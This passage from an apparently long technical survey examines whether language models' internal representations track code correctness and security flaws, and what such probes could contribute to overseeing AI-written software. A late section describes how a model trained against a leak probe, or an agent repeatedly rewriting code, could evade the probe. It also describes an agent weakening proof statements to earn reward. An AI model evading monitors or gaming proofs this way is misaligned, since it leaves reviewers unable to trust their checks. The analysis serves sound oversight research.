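| End of the code, as the model writes it | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| When asked if the code is correct | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.77 |

For Qwen, including the program barely improved the probe's overall score, so the probe's AUROC of 0.89 mostly reflected which problems Qwen tends to fail. For gpt-oss, however, the hidden states clearly distinguished correct from incorrect answers to the same problem.

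Much of that advantage disappeared when Campos and colleagues trained the probe on programs in one language and tested it on another. The score for gpt-oss fell from 0.78 to 0.62, even though the programs solved problems from the same collection. A signal that reflected only what programs do should have transferred better. In their main comparison of several kinds of predictor, every method had an AUROC between 0.58 and 0.64 on pairs from the same problem when tested on a new language.

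They also trained predictors on LiveCodeBench and tested them on BigCodeBench, and vice versa. The hidden-state probe for Qwen had an AUROC of 0.70 when trained on BigCodeBench and tested on LiveCodeBench. Asking the model whether the program was correct, and using its probability of "yes" as the score, gave 0.82 and needed no labelled examples.

A better test of correctness would pair the same programs with different tasks. The failed attempt above, which starts its loop at position 1, would be correct if the task asked for odd numbers at odd positions. A version that starts at position 0 is correct for the original task. Each program is right for one task and wrong for the other, so a probe could not predict the label from the program or the task alone, and source, style and difficulty would be useless as cues. If a linear probe still succeeded, that would be good evidence that the model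 had compared the program with its specification.

### A representation of the verdict

Campos and colleagues used interchange interventions to locate the information in a model's hidden states that it uses to judge whether a program is correct. In each of several layers, they searched for six directions such that copying a hidden state's values along them from one program's run into another's would make the model give the second program the first one's verdict. In layers 17 to 21 of gpt-oss, this produced the intended verdict in 91 to 95% of cases.

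The model uses this information, but it is not a reliable guide to whether the program is correct. Without written reasoning, the models' verdicts were only 57 to 74% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. Campos and colleagues then tested whether those directions could identify which verdicts to trust. They trained a probe on the directions and treated a clear "yes" or "no" reading as a sign that the verdict was right. In programming languages absent from its training data, the gpt-oss probe had an AUROC of 0.52 to 0.58, no better than probes on random directions.

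The same method worked better for Qwen. In new languages, the method's probe had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.67 for an ordinary probe on the full hidden state and 0.64 for Qwen's confidence in its verdict. This advantage came mainly from recognising problems on which Qwen's verdicts were unreliable. It did not carry over from LiveCodeBench to BigCodeBench, where the probe's AUROC was 0.49.

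Campos and colleagues searched for the directions using only programs that the models judged correctly. For these programs the model's verdict matches the truth, so the search could not show which of the two the directions carry. Programs that the model misjudges would separate them. If the hidden state from a faulty program that the model wrongly accepts also makes it accept other programs, the directions carry the model's verdict, regardless of whether the program is correct.

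The model uses this signal, unlike a property that is decodable but unused, but the signal represents the model's judgment of the code rather than a property of the code itself. The intervention in the five-part standard guards against confusing the two by checking for specific consequences, such as whether the log grows.

### Ranking a flaw above its repair

Security experiments can often control for difficulty by comparing a flawed function with its repaired version. In Wiryadi's test on 147 real vulnerabilities, the probes ranked the flawed function above the repaired one in 61 to 67% of cases. Ranking by the same models' probabilities for "yes" and "no" succeeded in 34 to 50% of cases with a plain prompt, 35 to 57% with worked examples and 45 to 58% with step-by-step reasoning. Prompting got no credit for ties, which may have widened the gap slightly.

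The training examples covered four types of flaw: SQL injection, command injection, cross-site scripting and path traversal. All four occur when a program uses untrusted input in a sensitive operation without first making it safe, so they are failures of integrity, the counterpart of noninterference for untrusted data. The test cases involved other types of flaw, so the probes cannot have succeeded just by recognising these four.

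They could still have responded to how repairs look. Repairs often add a check or a call that cleans the input, and these additions can look alike across types of flaw. A classifier given only the function's length and the names of the functions it calls would show how well such surface features separate flawed code from repaired code. Comparing a proper repair with an equally long edit that leaves the flaw in place would be a stricter test. Wiryadi also reports that preliminary probes for flaws found mostly in C and C++ did no better than chance, but it is unclear whether the cause was the language, the type of flaw or a shortage of examples.

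### Steering towards secure code

Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues (2026), in *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation*, built a direction for security from pairs of secure and insecure programs. They showed six models both programs in each pair, labelled A and B, and recorded the hidden state after each possible choice. The direction was the average difference between the hidden states for the secure and insecure choices.

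Directions from different programming languages were similar, as measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The similarities between the Python, C++ and Java directions were 0.86 to 0.95 in Code Llama and 0.58 to 0.85 in the general-purpose model Llama 3.1. In Llama 3.1, the security and correctness directions for Python had a similarity of only 0.02. The models therefore don't seem to represent all bad code with a single direction, although the security and correctness examples came from different datasets, which could also make the directions differ.

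Wendlinger and colleagues also tested whether Llama 3.1's hidden states distinguish four types of vulnerability: unsafe use of `eval()`, unsafe loading of stored objects, memory errors and poor checking of inputs. They reduced each hidden state to two numbers and trained a linear classifier on them. Its F1 score rose from 0.41 in the first layer to a peak of 0.72 in layer 14. However, some of these types are easy to recognise from the text. The word `eval` is almost enough to identify the first type, and memory errors occur mostly in C and C++. The classifier might therefore have identified topics or languages rather than what makes each program unsafe.

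To test the effect of the security direction, they added it to the hidden states while the models completed programs. In one example, Llama 3.1 built a database query by joining pieces of text, which allows SQL injection, when they steered it away from security. When they steered it towards security, it used placeholders that prevent the attack. This table gives the share of completions that passed both functional tests and security checks by two static analysers:

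| Model | Steered away from security | Not steered | Steered towards security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32% | 33% | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% | 50% | 53% |
| Mistral 7B | 37% | 44% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 47% | 53% | 60% |
| Code Llama 7B | 43% | 42% | 48% |
| StarCoder2 7B | 42% | 46% | 46% |

Steering towards security raised every model's score, though StarCoder2's rose by less than one percentage point. Steering the other way lowered the scores of four models, but not those of Llama 3.1 or Code Llama. Some of the improvement came from the models writing more programs that worked. DeepSeek's pass rate on the functional tests alone rose from 80% to 84%, and the share of its working programs that were secure rose from 60% to 65%.

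The steering results from Wendlinger and colleagues support the claim that the direction makes familiar secure coding patterns more likely. They don't establish the broader conclusion the researchers draw, that models are often aware of vulnerabilities as they write them. A model can switch to query placeholders because they are common in secure code, without representing the path from untrusted text to the database. Stronger steering of Llama 3.1 produced more code that passed the security checks but less code that worked, and the researchers note that a program that does nothing is the most secure.

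### Heads that respond to safe code

In *Dissecting the Black Box*, Al Atiiq, Zhou and Gehrmann (2026) offer a possible explanation of how a model classifies code as vulnerable. They gave Gemma-2-2b, a small general-purpose model, 472 C and C++ functions, half of them vulnerable, and compared how its attention heads behaved on the vulnerable and safe functions it classified correctly. The five heads that differed most all focused more sharply on particular tokens in the safe functions.

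Al Atiiq and colleagues interpret these heads as detectors of safe patterns, such as checks that an index is within bounds. On their account, the model calls a function vulnerable when the detectors fail to respond. Function length could also cause the difference, because a head can spread its attention over more tokens in a longer function. Matching the vulnerable and safe functions by length would help rule this out.

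The interventions do not fit the account well either. If inactive detectors lead to the answer "vulnerable", then switching one off should make the model give that answer more often. The researchers switched off one of the five heads and tested functions that the model had originally classified correctly:

| Component removed | Vulnerable functions still caught | Safe functions still accepted |
|---|---|---|
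| One of the five heads, in the first layer | 62% | 95% |
| 20 neurons in layer 7 that respond to vulnerable code | 51% | 94% |
| Layer 11, replaced by its average activity | 6% | 65% |

Removing the head mostly made the model miss vulnerabilities, which is the opposite of what the account predicts. The results for the 20 neurons suggest that the model needs an active signal to call code vulnerable and otherwise tends to answer "safe".

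These figures also make the model look better than it was. The model had originally classified every function in the test correctly, so changing the model could only lower its accuracy. The overall accuracies reported by Al Atiiq and colleagues imply that only about 27% of these functions were vulnerable. If the test included every function the model had classified correctly, the model had originally missed most vulnerable functions.

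Most of these heads come early in the model, which Al Atiiq and colleagues take as a sign that it relies more on local syntax than on deep reasoning about behaviour. They warn that an attacker could add an irrelevant check to make vulnerable code look safe. Programmers can also write an ineffective check by accident. The bounds check in WANILLA's board-game function doesn't stop negative coordinates, but a head that responds to bounds checks could still respond to it.

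### The closest approach to a specific property

None of these experiments shows that a model tracks a specific semantic property, because their labels combine too many kinds of mistake and the surface cues are too strong. Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy (2026) came closer in *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* by studying one type of flaw at a time.

One study made small random changes to the prompts for security-sensitive tasks, then tested whether the resulting code worked and was secure. In one case, changing "otherwise," to "otherwiseV" made DeepSeek-Coder-33B leave out a check that stops an archive from writing files outside its folder. The study trained a separate probe for each model, language and type of flaw to predict the outcome from the hidden state at the end of the prompt. Because each probe saw versions of nearly the same prompt, differences in difficulty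 between tasks cannot explain its success.

The average AUROC was 0.75 for flaws in which untrusted input reaches a sensitive operation, and 0.67 for insecure settings such as a weak encryption algorithm. Sternfeld and colleagues suggest that models determine a function's structure, including whether it checks its input, before they start writing it, and determine individual settings later. They sorted the flaws into the two groups by hand, apparently after seeing the scores, so the difference needs an independent test. The probes' training and test prompts also often contained different changes to the same word, which could have made prediction easier.

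The result is about what a model will write, not what it understands about existing code. A model could plan to include an input check because similar prompts usually lead to one. Testing whether it follows untrusted input through a program requires versions that all contain the same safe pattern:

```python
def find(conn, typed):
    a = typed
    b = quote(typed)
    return conn.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = " + a)
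```

Here `quote` turns any text into a harmless value for the query. The function is vulnerable because it puts the original text, `a`, into the query. Using `b` instead makes it safe, as does swapping the right-hand sides of the two assignments, but making both changes leaves it vulnerable. All four versions call `quote`, so a detector of safe patterns could not tell the safe versions from the vulnerable ones.

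If a linear probe could distinguish the vulnerable version from the safe one, a researcher could test whether the model uses what the probe reads. Suppose `typed` is `'x' OR 1=1` and no user has that text as a name. The vulnerable version returns every user, because `1=1` is always true, while the safe version returns none. The researcher could ask the model which users each version returns, without mentioning security, and swap the relevant part of the hidden state between the two versions. If the model uses that information, its answers should swap too.

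## What could these representations support in the oversight of AI-written software?

How accurate a probe would need to be at telling the vulnerable versions of `find` from the safe ones depends on how people would use it. A reviewer could use it to decide what to read first even if it only beat chance, but it would have to miss almost nothing before the reviewer could rely on it instead of reading the code. Nobody seems to have published a probe for halting, side effects or leaks, so the relevant measurements come from probes for security flaws and correctness.

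### Choosing what to review first

Suppose that 1 in 1,000 code changes leaks a secret, and that a probe flags 90% of the changes that leak and 5% of those that don't. For every 1,000 changes, it will flag on average:

- 1 × 0.90 = 0.9 changes that leak
- 999 × 0.05 ≈ 50 changes that don't

Fewer than 2% of these 51 or so flags mark actual leaks, so a reviewer has to read about 56 flagged changes, on average, to find one. For half of the flags to mark actual leaks, the probe could flag only about 1 in 1,100 harmless changes.

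The ranking can still save a lot of work. A reviewer with time to read 51 of the 1,000 changes has a 90% chance of catching the leak by reading the flagged ones, compared with 5% by choosing at random. But if nobody would otherwise review the changes, the probe adds 51 reviews. Whether finding a leak is worth an average of 56 reviews depends on how much harm the leak would do.

The probe in this example is also better than any that researchers have measured for security flaws. Wiryadi's best probe had an AUROC of 0.85 on familiar types of flaw. If the scores of flawed and sound code follow bell curves of equal width, a probe that catches 90% of leaks with 5% false alarms has an AUROC of about 0.98. The table applies the same assumption to an AUROC of 0.85:

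| Probe | Leaks caught | False alarms | Flags per 1,000 changes | Flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC 0.98 | 90% | 5% | 51 | 1.8% |
| AUROC 0.85, same false alarms | 43% | 5% | 50 | 0.9% |
| AUROC 0.85, same leaks caught | 90% | 43% | 427 | 0.2% |

Flags are much more reliable when the problem is common. Wiryadi cites audits that found at least one security weakness in 24 to 29% of Python and JavaScript snippets written by AI assistants. If 25% of changes had the flaw, 86% of the flags from the probe in the first row would be correct.

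The same effect appears when a reviewer knows that a program is wrong and only has to find the mistake. Klassert (2026), in *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, used hidden states to rank the lines of incorrect programs by how likely each was to be the point of failure. In the best setting, the faulty line was among the top three 81% of the time. Predicting faulty lines was much harder when correct programs were mixed in.

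Ranking flagged code by whether the flaw is real doesn't help every review queue, though. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic's models had flagged 37,966 candidate bugs in its vulnerability disclosure programme. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94% as valid, but maintainers had patched only 629. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that Anthropic blamed an earlier backlog on a shortage of people to check the findings. When nearly every flag is real, reviewers need to know which bugs are most serious, and a probe trained to separate flawed code from sound code may not rank bugs by severity.

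### Proposals that a checker can reject

False alarms take up much less of a reviewer's time if a program can check each one. For a suspected leak, a tool could run the flagged code on inputs that differ only in the secret and show the reviewer any two runs whose public outputs differ.

Showing that code doesn't leak requires a proof, and a model can help to find one. This function looks as though it might leak:

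```python
def tally(n, secret):
    i = 0
    total = 0
    while i < n:
        i = i + 1
        total = total + 3
    if total != 3 * i and secret:
        log.append(total)
```

An analyser that tracks only ranges or parity can't rule out the write to `log`. Suppose a model proposes that `total == 3 * i` whenever the program reaches the top of the loop. A fact of this kind, which holds before every pass, is called a loop invariant. The checker tests three conditions:

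1. The invariant holds at the start, since 0 = 3 × 0.
2. Each pass preserves it, since adding 1 to `i` and 3 to `total` changes both sides by 3.
3. It is enough to prove the claim. When the loop ends, `total != 3 * i` is false, so the function never writes to `log` and cannot leak through it.

If the model proposed `total == 2 * i`, the checker would reject it at step 2. The proposal `i >= 0` is true but fails step 3 because it doesn't constrain `total`. Soundness depends on the checker, not the model, so bad proposals, such as the invalid witnesses GPT-5 often wrote for endless loops, only cause delays.

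Programmers can already use this method. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, which sometimes needs hints such as loop invariants and ranking functions. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) describes a tool that uses a language model and a search procedure to add these hints. People want this help because proofs can be much longer than the code they verify. The same piece gives the example of CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness, whose proofs take eight times as many lines as the compiler.

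In these systems, the model's proposals are text, so nobody needs to read its hidden states. A probe could still help decide what to try first. Suppose half of a set of programs halt, and an analyser can search for ten minutes for a proof that a program halts or for ten minutes for a proof that it loops. If, for each program, one of the two searches succeeds, trying them in random order takes 15 minutes on average. Using a termination probe that is right 80% of the time to choose the order reduces the average to 12 minutes, and the verdicts are just as reliable.

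### Why a probe cannot clear code

Clearing a change means deciding that nobody needs to look at it. By Rice's theorem, every probe for a semantic property misjudges some programs, so it can't provide the guarantee that a proof does. A team might still be tempted to accept rare mistakes. In the first example, the 949 unflagged changes contain 0.1 leaks on average, or about one in 9,500, compared with one in 1,000 among all changes.

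That figure depends on the probe catching 90% of leaks, and measured probes are much less accurate. With a fixed cut-off, Wiryadi's probes misclassified 23 to 28% of functions, even though the training data included the same types of flaw. For new types of flaw, Wiryadi only compared each flawed function with its own repaired version, which a new program doesn't have. Probes that rank examples well can also label them badly, as the probes for variable roles showed. Wiryadi names a reliable cut-off as the main step still needed before deployment.

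It would also take a lot of testing to show that a better probe was safe to rely on. If a probe catches all N leaking programs in a test, we can be 95% confident that it misses at most about 3/N of such programs. A probe with a perfect score on 147 programs, the number of single-function vulnerabilities in Wiryadi's main test, could still have a miss rate of about 2%. Showing that the rate was below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 leaking programs with no misses. Even then, the result would apply only to programs like those in the test, and coding agents change every few months.

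If a sound analyser finds no leak, that result holds for every pair of runs, however the code is written. A low probe score carries no such guarantee, so it can justify reviewing a change later but not skipping the review.

### Judgements where no checker exists

Mitchell and Wang proposed *Agentic Interpretation*, the method mentioned earlier, in May 2026 for questions that no verifier can settle, often because the evidence is in documentation or security notices rather than the code. Their example is a service that handles money-transfer requests. It uses one outside library to parse each request and another to verify its signature, and neither library's source code is available. The goal is to show that the service uses only data that is signed and well formed.

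The method divides this goal into seven claims about parts of the program and how they fit together, and a model gives each claim one grade for the supporting evidence and one for the opposing evidence. The pairs of grades form a lattice, an ordered set in which any two values have a lowest value that is at least as high as both. When a new search adds to an old one, the claim gets that combined value. In the example, the analysis goes like this:

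1. The parser's documentation gives weak support to the claim that the parser is safe.
2. The signature library works as described, but its documentation doesn't mention some of the protections that the service needs. This is weak evidence that its checks are too narrow.
3. The service's own code uses the data without checking it, so any bad data that gets past the two libraries will reach the transfer.
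4. The parser now matters more, so the model examines it again. This time it searches for a specific kind of attack and finds a security notice about the version in use.
5. The notice is strong evidence against the parser, and then against the whole goal.

A single broad question might have ended with the documentation in step 1. Each claim has one grade on each side, and each grade can rise at most twice, from absent to weak and from weak to strong. With seven claims, the process stops after at most 28 changes, as long as every call to the model finishes.

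The method isn't sound, because a grade records only the evidence the model found and how the model judged it. The grades have settled when the analysis stops, but they could all be wrong. The result can also depend on the order in which the model examines the claims, whereas in a classical analysis the order normally affects only the speed. Because grades never fall, the basic version can't lower a "strong" grade the model gave by mistake.

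Mitchell and Wang also suggest recording what each grade is based on, on a scale from the model's opinion alone to a check by a tool or a person. The record keeps strong but unchecked evidence separate from weak but checked evidence, so that the two are never combined into "strong and checked". A probe's output would belong at the bottom of this scale, because a reviewer can't inspect the evidence behind it. Mitchell and Wang have not yet built or tested the system, so it is unknown whether it works better than a single prompt.

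### Machine-checked proofs for 123 libraries

Where a checker exists, models can now write proofs on a large scale. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a formal methods company, in which Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. A fuzz test can try only some of the possible inputs. The project turned existing tests into statements about all inputs up to a certain size:

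For every input smaller than 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion.

Claude wrote proofs of these statements for 239 entry points, the places where a fuzz test passes data to a library, and the kernel of the Rocq proof assistant checked them. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). No person could read that much, but the guarantee depends on the kernel and the statements, not on anyone reading the proofs.

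Trying to prove the code correct also exposed bugs in it. A Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), says that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One bug let certain inputs overflow a buffer in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

The guarantee has clear limits:

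| The proofs cover | They leave out |
|---|---|
| Inputs under 64 MB at the 239 entry points | Larger inputs and other ways of calling the libraries |
| A mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and Linux, with a fixed amount of memory | Other processors and faults in real hardware |
| Programs with one thread and all their code linked in advance | Multi-threaded programs and libraries loaded while a program runs |
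| Crashes, memory errors and failed assertions | Any other kind of bug |

Anthropic is also publishing statements that Claude could not prove, so 123 is a count of successes and not a success rate.

The version of `f` with `>` shows why the last row of the table matters. It never crashes on whole numbers, so it could pass a proof of this kind and still leak `secret`. Fuzz tests usually check one run at a time, but detecting a leak requires comparing two. The original `f` would fail the proof because it never exits when `n` is 4. If "exits normally" requires every run to finish, the proofs also establish termination on the inputs they cover.

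Other teams are working on the processor limit. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a machine-checked proof about a complete Linux program compiled for x86, which is much more common than RISC-V but harder to model. The project combines frontier models with guidance from human experts. Both projects verify compiled code, so their proofs don't depend on the compiler being correct.

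### From properties to intentions

A proof checker can confirm that a statement follows from a description of the program, but not that the description fits the program or that the statement is what anyone wanted. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as models make proofs easier to produce, confirming those last two things becomes the main difficulty. They write for Runtime Verification, a company that works on formal verification, but their examples support the point.

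In one study, researchers asked Claude for a formal description of how Etcd, a database, implements a protocol called Raft. Claude essentially reproduced the description from the original Raft paper, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. Across frontier models, such descriptions scored nearly 100% on syntax but only about 46% on agreement with the real code. This is the problem of surface cues again, because Claude reproduced a familiar text instead of describing what this particular program does. Proofs about compiled code avoid the step of translating the program into a formal description, but they still need an accurate model of the processor and operating system.

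A formal statement can also be wrong without anyone noticing. Tolmach and Klaus describe a tool that had to translate the deliberately false step "3^x = 5, so 3^(x+2) = 51" into formal mathematics. The right answer is 45, because 3^(x+2) is 9 times 3^x. The tool declared x to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3^x = 5. Anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false step became provable. A security proof could go wrong in the same way, for example by assuming that `secret` is always false.

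Intent matters even when a checker or probe is correct. If the hospital wants the colleague to know which patients tested positive, the write to `log` in `f` is intentional, but a proof of noninterference would still fail.

A program's semantic properties cannot show why it leaks a secret. A model can write exactly the same leaking program by mistake or on purpose. Any difference would lie in what led to the program, such as the model's instructions, its written reasoning or its hidden states while it wrote. A probe for purpose would need reliably labelled examples of deliberate and accidental flaws, which are much harder to obtain than labels for leaks.

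### Author models and reviewer models

Wiryadi points out that the most widely used coding agents are closed, so a team that uses them can't read the hidden states of the model that wrote its code, though the companies that develop the agents can. The team can instead give the finished code to an open model and read that model's hidden states.

The model that writes the code has information that a separate reviewer may lack, including the conversation that led to the code and any plans for what comes next. Its hidden states are also available before the code is finished. Klassert's probes on author models reached an AUROC of up to 0.90 on programming-contest problems but generally did worse on tasks closer to real software projects. Klassert's study with Campos and Ulges suggests that much of such a score can come from recognising hard problems.

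A separate reviewer model is less likely to share the mistakes of the model that wrote the code. Suppose the model that wrote `f` wrongly concluded that the loop always ends. Its hidden states would probably represent the call as halting, so even a probe that decoded them perfectly would give the wrong answer. Another model might notice that the loop skips past 1, although models trained on similar data can make similar mistakes. One reviewer can also check code from many sources, including people.

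Published results don't show whether it works better to probe the model that writes the code or an independent model that reviews it. Campos and colleagues found a slightly better signal while a model wrote code than when they asked it about the code afterwards, but neither signal came from an independent reviewer. Wiryadi tested independent reviewers on publicly disclosed vulnerabilities and left agent-written code to future work. A direct comparison would need an open author model and a reviewer of similar ability, with both probes scored on the same programs.

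### When a probe becomes a target

A probe that was accurate on past programs may not stay accurate once developers train a model to lower the probe's score. If they train a code-writing model to lower a leak probe's score on its hidden states, the model can learn to write fewer leaks, but it can also learn to represent leaks in a way the probe doesn't detect. Both changes lower the score, so the training doesn't favour writing fewer leaks over hiding them from the probe.

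A probe on a separate reviewer model avoids part of this problem, because training the model that writes the code does not change the reviewer's hidden states for a given program. The writing model can still learn to produce code that the probe misclassifies.

Selection can have a similar effect without any training. Suppose an agent keeps rewriting a leaking change until the probe stops flagging it, and the probe catches the leak 90% of the time on each attempt. If the probe's errors were independent, the leak would have a 65% chance of getting through within ten attempts. In practice the errors would be related, so the chance could be lower, but the 90% detection rate measured on single attempts would no longer apply.

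Proofs are more robust here because a correct checker rejects invalid proofs. But Tolmach and Klaus note that an agent rewarded for completing proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement being proved instead of finding the bug, so a person or a separate process has to set the statement in advance. For a probe, developers can keep its scores out of training and regularly measure its accuracy on new programs with known labels.

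### Are internal signals still worth having?

If a model is already reading or writing the code, checking its internal signals with a linear probe adds almost no computation. A probe on a hidden state of 4,096 numbers needs 4,096 multiplications, while a model with 7 billion parameters needs about 7 billion for each token. The probe can also give a warning partway through a function, before there is a complete program to test.

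Klassert adds that real projects often have incomplete tests and vague requirements, so a method that needs neither tests nor requirements would be valuable. The probe needs neither when it is in use, but someone had to decide which programs counted as correct in its training data. The probe applies that definition to new code, where it may not fit. To detect leaks, it would also need information about which data is secret.

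The opposing view is that proofs and tests make these signals unnecessary. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, would rather have AI prove its code correct than have people review it, and expects cheaper proofs to make this practical. Anthropic's project makes that expectation more credible, and it didn't require knowing what Claude represents internally.

Proofs have the clearest advantage for properties that people can state once for all programs, such as halting on every input or never crashing. A proof about leaks needs a policy, and a proof of full correctness needs a specification for each program. Models can help write these too. *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, by Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, describes an agent that infers general rules a piece of code should obey, then tests the code on many inputs to find violations. It found bugs in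 the widely used Python packages NumPy, SciPy and Pandas. Such a test can't show that a rule always holds, but a failure gives the reviewer a specific input to examine.

Language models can help find bugs without a probe, even when nobody has written down the rules a program should follow. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares four ways of using them to find bugs that break such unwritten rules and that automated tools rarely flag. The simplest worked best. Probes have not clearly outperformed simple methods. On a new benchmark, Campos and colleagues got better results by asking Qwen whether its program was correct than by using a probe.

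An internal signal is therefore most promising as a cheap filter before a slower, more reliable method. Suppose a thorough analysis costs $10 per change. Analysing all 1,000 changes in the first example would cost $10,000. Analysing only those flagged by the probe with an AUROC of 0.98 would cost about $510 and miss 10% of the leaks. With an AUROC of 0.85, catching the same share would cost about $4,270. If the analysis cost only a few cents, it would make more sense to skip the probe and analyse every change.
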